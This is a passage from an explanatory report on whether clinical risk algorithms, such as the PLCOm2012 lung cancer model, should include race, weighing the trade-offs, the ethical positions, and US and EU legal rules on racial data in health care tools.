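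| For every 1,000 people screened | Cancers | Deaths prevented | Years gained per death prevented | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 22 | 3.3 | 12 | 39.6 |
| White patients | 20 | 3.0 | 14 | 42.0 |

Without race, Black and White patients rank equally. Adding race puts Black patients first in a ranking by cancer risk and White patients first in a ranking by years gained. The estimates are equally accurate in both rankings.

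Whether the ranking reverses depends on the size of the differences in cancer risk and life expectancy. With these life expectancies, Black patients would come first in both rankings if their cancer risk were more than about 17% higher than White patients' (14 / 12 = 1.17). The gap in PLCOm2012 is larger than that, so Black patients would still come first.

A study of national survey data also suggests that counting years of life need not disadvantage Black patients. Landy and colleagues (2021) compared the share of its potential benefit from screening that each group would receive. Under the draft of the task force's current criteria, this share was smaller for Black Americans than for White Americans. The gap nearly closed when the criteria were expanded to include the people whom a model predicted would gain the most years of life. The same change narrowed the gap for Hispanic Americans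 only slightly and left the gap for Asian Americans unchanged.

If the rankings do conflict, better data won't settle which one to use. In the example, giving 1,000 scans to Black patients instead of White patients prevents 0.3 more deaths but saves 2.4 fewer years of life. Someone who wants the most years from each scan will accept the ranking by years of life, while someone who puts antisubordination first will object that it counts the effects of past disadvantage against the people who suffered them.

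A compromise is to use race when estimating cancer risk but not when estimating life expectancy. In the example, this would put Black patients first but give up those 2.4 years. The compromise would be wrong for a patient deciding for herself, because a shorter life expectancy reduces what she can gain from a scan but not the harms of testing.

*Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* calls on institutions to identify such trade-offs explicitly and establish who is accountable for the results. To do this, the health system should record the two rankings, the number of deaths and years at stake, the reason for the choice and the names of those who made it. It should also record what race stands in for and which better measures the team looked for. Without this record, whoever takes over the model can't tell when the reason for the choice no longer applies.

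The health system should reopen the question if scanners become plentiful again, if the clinics start serving a different population, or if a new input makes the race term unnecessary. It should also look at what happened to patients. New York City's health department made this kind of follow-up part of a coalition of 11 health systems that it launched in 2021. According to the National Academies, members agreed to end race adjustment in kidney, lung and birth calculations and to measure how racial inequities changed as a result. They also planned to offer faster care to patients whom the old adjustments had delayed or harmed.

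### Published criteria for keeping race

In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) offers health system leaders criteria for keeping race or ancestry as a model variable, a checklist to use before buying a tool, and sample contract clauses. Runquist also assigns particular decisions to particular leadership roles, whereas earlier criteria leave open who should decide, and proposes a lighter version for small hospitals and those that serve many poor patients. Runquist acknowledges that the evidence is deepest on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups. Those gaps matter for a model like PLCOm2012, which lowers estimates for Asian and Hispanic patients.

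The criteria of Vyas and colleagues, Were and colleagues and the GUIDE panel all require solid evidence for the race term and consideration of its effect on inequities. The first two also require an explanation for the racial difference, but the GUIDE panel does not. PLCOm2012's higher risk estimate for Black patients might therefore pass the panel's test for use in a patient's own decision but fail the test of Vyas and colleagues, because researchers still dispute why Black smokers get lung cancer after less smoking.

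In 2021, the Preventive Services Task Force applied a different standard to risk models, requiring evidence that selecting people with a model would lead to better health outcomes, not just greater accuracy. It lacked that evidence, so it kept its simple criteria of age and smoking. Few of the calculators in use would meet this standard, whether or not they include race. The standard also has a drawback, because simple criteria make errors too, and those errors affect Black smokers more.

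None of these criteria specifies how much better a race-aware model has to be. For lung cancer, a hospital has to judge whether changing the advice for one person in 20 is worth the risk of offending patients or reinforcing false beliefs about biology. It also has to judge how much uncertainty to tolerate in a small group, and whether a gain for one minority group can justify a loss for another.

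### The case for never using race

In *From Race-Based to Race-Conscious Medicine*, Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020) reject the use of race as a biological variable in care. They describe race-based medicine as treating patients differently by race because of research that assumes race is biological. They contrast this with race-conscious medicine, which regards racism as the cause of unequal health. A doctor using the race-conscious approach would drop race adjustments but still ask how racism has affected a patient's housing, stress or earlier care.

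Someone who holds this view can argue for a ban without claiming that every race term is inaccurate. The medical profession has judged exceptions badly in the past. The developers of the STONE score and the birth calculator thought their race terms were justified, and many laboratories took decades to question the race adjustment in lung tests. A model's output can also be used for new purposes, whatever its developers intended. For example, a kidney estimate that a laboratory produces for diagnosis goes on to determine waiting time for a transplant. Where researchers have measured the benefit of using race, it has usually been small, and nobody has measured the harm of teaching each new generation of doctors that bodies differ by race. A simple ban might therefore do less damage than a thorough procedure that busy institutions apply carelessly. It would also push developers to measure the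 causes that race stands in for.

The best argument against a ban is that it can harm the people it is meant to protect. If the higher risk for Black smokers in PLCOm2012 is real, dropping race would mean fewer scans for them, and they already miss out under criteria based on smoking alone. A doctor who believes racism causes illness has reason to want that risk in the estimate until researchers can measure its causes directly. A hospital could limit the danger of the race term becoming permanent by setting a date on which it expires unless new evidence supports it.

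This reply works best for a calculator with one well-defined use. It is weaker for a number such as the kidney estimate, which many people use without ever seeing the statement of purpose. In that case, a rule against using race has an advantage, because nobody needs to monitor how each user applies the result.

### The case for always using race when it improves accuracy

The opposite view is broader than Manski's, since Manski assumes that one patient's care doesn't affect anyone else's. The best argument for it, even when care is scarce, is that estimating risk is separate from deciding what to do about it, so an accurate estimate doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. In the earlier example of 200 treatment places, a manager with race-aware estimates could still choose the lottery that a manager without them had to use. On this view, a developer who leaves out race to make a ranking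 fairer makes a value judgment for everyone and hides what is lost by it. The more honest approach, on the same view, is to keep the estimate accurate and put any concern for fairness into the decision rule, where patients can see it and object.

The argument is strong against developers who remove race without checking who gains and who loses. But it holds only if the model predicts the outcome that matters, and a model that predicts cost doesn't do that for a care program meant for the sickest patients. No one can tell whether a more accurate model is more useful without knowing its purpose.

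Separating estimates from values also requires that the people who receive a score be free to correct for its effects, and often they aren't. The clinic that offered a trial of labor only to patients scoring above 63% gave its staff the cutoff along with the score. A transplant program that ranked patients by expected survival, with race included, would have to add points back by race to undo the effect, which is harder to defend in an American court than leaving race out at the start. The separation works for a manager who has the authority and time to design the decision rule, but a developer who knows that users will simply follow the ranking has to consider its effects.

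### What American law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every American hospital. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools," which include AI systems, equations and paper flowcharts.

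Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Both duties have applied since May 2025, and they cover those who use a tool, not companies that only develop it. The rule does not require hospitals to tell patients which tools they use.

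Hospitals can identify such tools by reading published research, consulting registries of AI tools or asking vendors what inputs a tool uses, according to guidance from the HHS Office for Civil Rights. The office judges each hospital's efforts case by case and may expect more of large hospitals. Asking vendors will matter more now that the government is ending the requirement for model cards in certified health-record software.

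The rule does not ban race as an input. In its explanation of the rule, the HHS Office for Civil Rights gives the old kidney equation as an example of a tool that can discriminate. It also says hospitals may use tools to identify and address health disparities, as long as the use is not itself prohibited discrimination. It is unclear how that condition applies to a lung cancer model whose race term could bring more Black patients in for scans, because a Hispanic patient whom the same model excluded from scanning could complain of discrimination.

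A tool's purpose affects the legal analysis, but no stated purpose makes a race term lawful by itself. The rule covers tools that support clinical decisions, but not those used only for tasks such as billing or scheduling. When the office judges a hospital's efforts, it may also consider whether staff used a tool as its developer intended.

Two later changes have narrowed civil rights enforcement in health care. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The court left the section on decision support tools in place, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the rest of the rule remained in force.

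The second change matters more for race. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programs. That liability meant a hospital could break the rules by using a neutral policy that had unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. HHS will now act only on intentional discrimination, though it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent. The new rule also removed a provision that had let funded organizations give special consideration to race to reach groups they were underserving, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026).

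LeadingAge, an association of elder-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could influence how the government enforces both. The change moves federal policy toward anticlassification, whatever a model's purpose, and probably favors race-unaware models. A race-unaware model with unequal results, such as the care-management algorithm that predicted cost, has become harder to challenge under Title VI. A race-aware model can still be challenged as intentional discrimination because it uses race deliberately, and a hospital that adopted one to reduce disparities has lost a provision it might have cited in its defense.

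### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU AI Act regulates many medical AI systems as "high-risk." Article 10, as adopted in 2024, lets their developers process data on race or ethnic origin only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, such as synthetic or anonymized records, would not be enough. Developers must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin in December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, under an amendment described in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

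Under this provision, the purpose of handling racial data decides whether it is allowed. A developer may handle it to test a model for bias and fix it, but the provision doesn't settle whether the model should use race or give a hospital permission to enter a patient's ethnicity each time it calculates a risk. That permission depends on national restrictions, such as those in France, and on the EU's data protection law, which generally prohibits processing racial data but makes exceptions, including for explicit consent and medical care. A European hospital could therefore find it easier to audit a lung cancer model by ethnicity than to use ethnicity in the model, even if the audit showed that the race-unaware version was missing cancers in one group.
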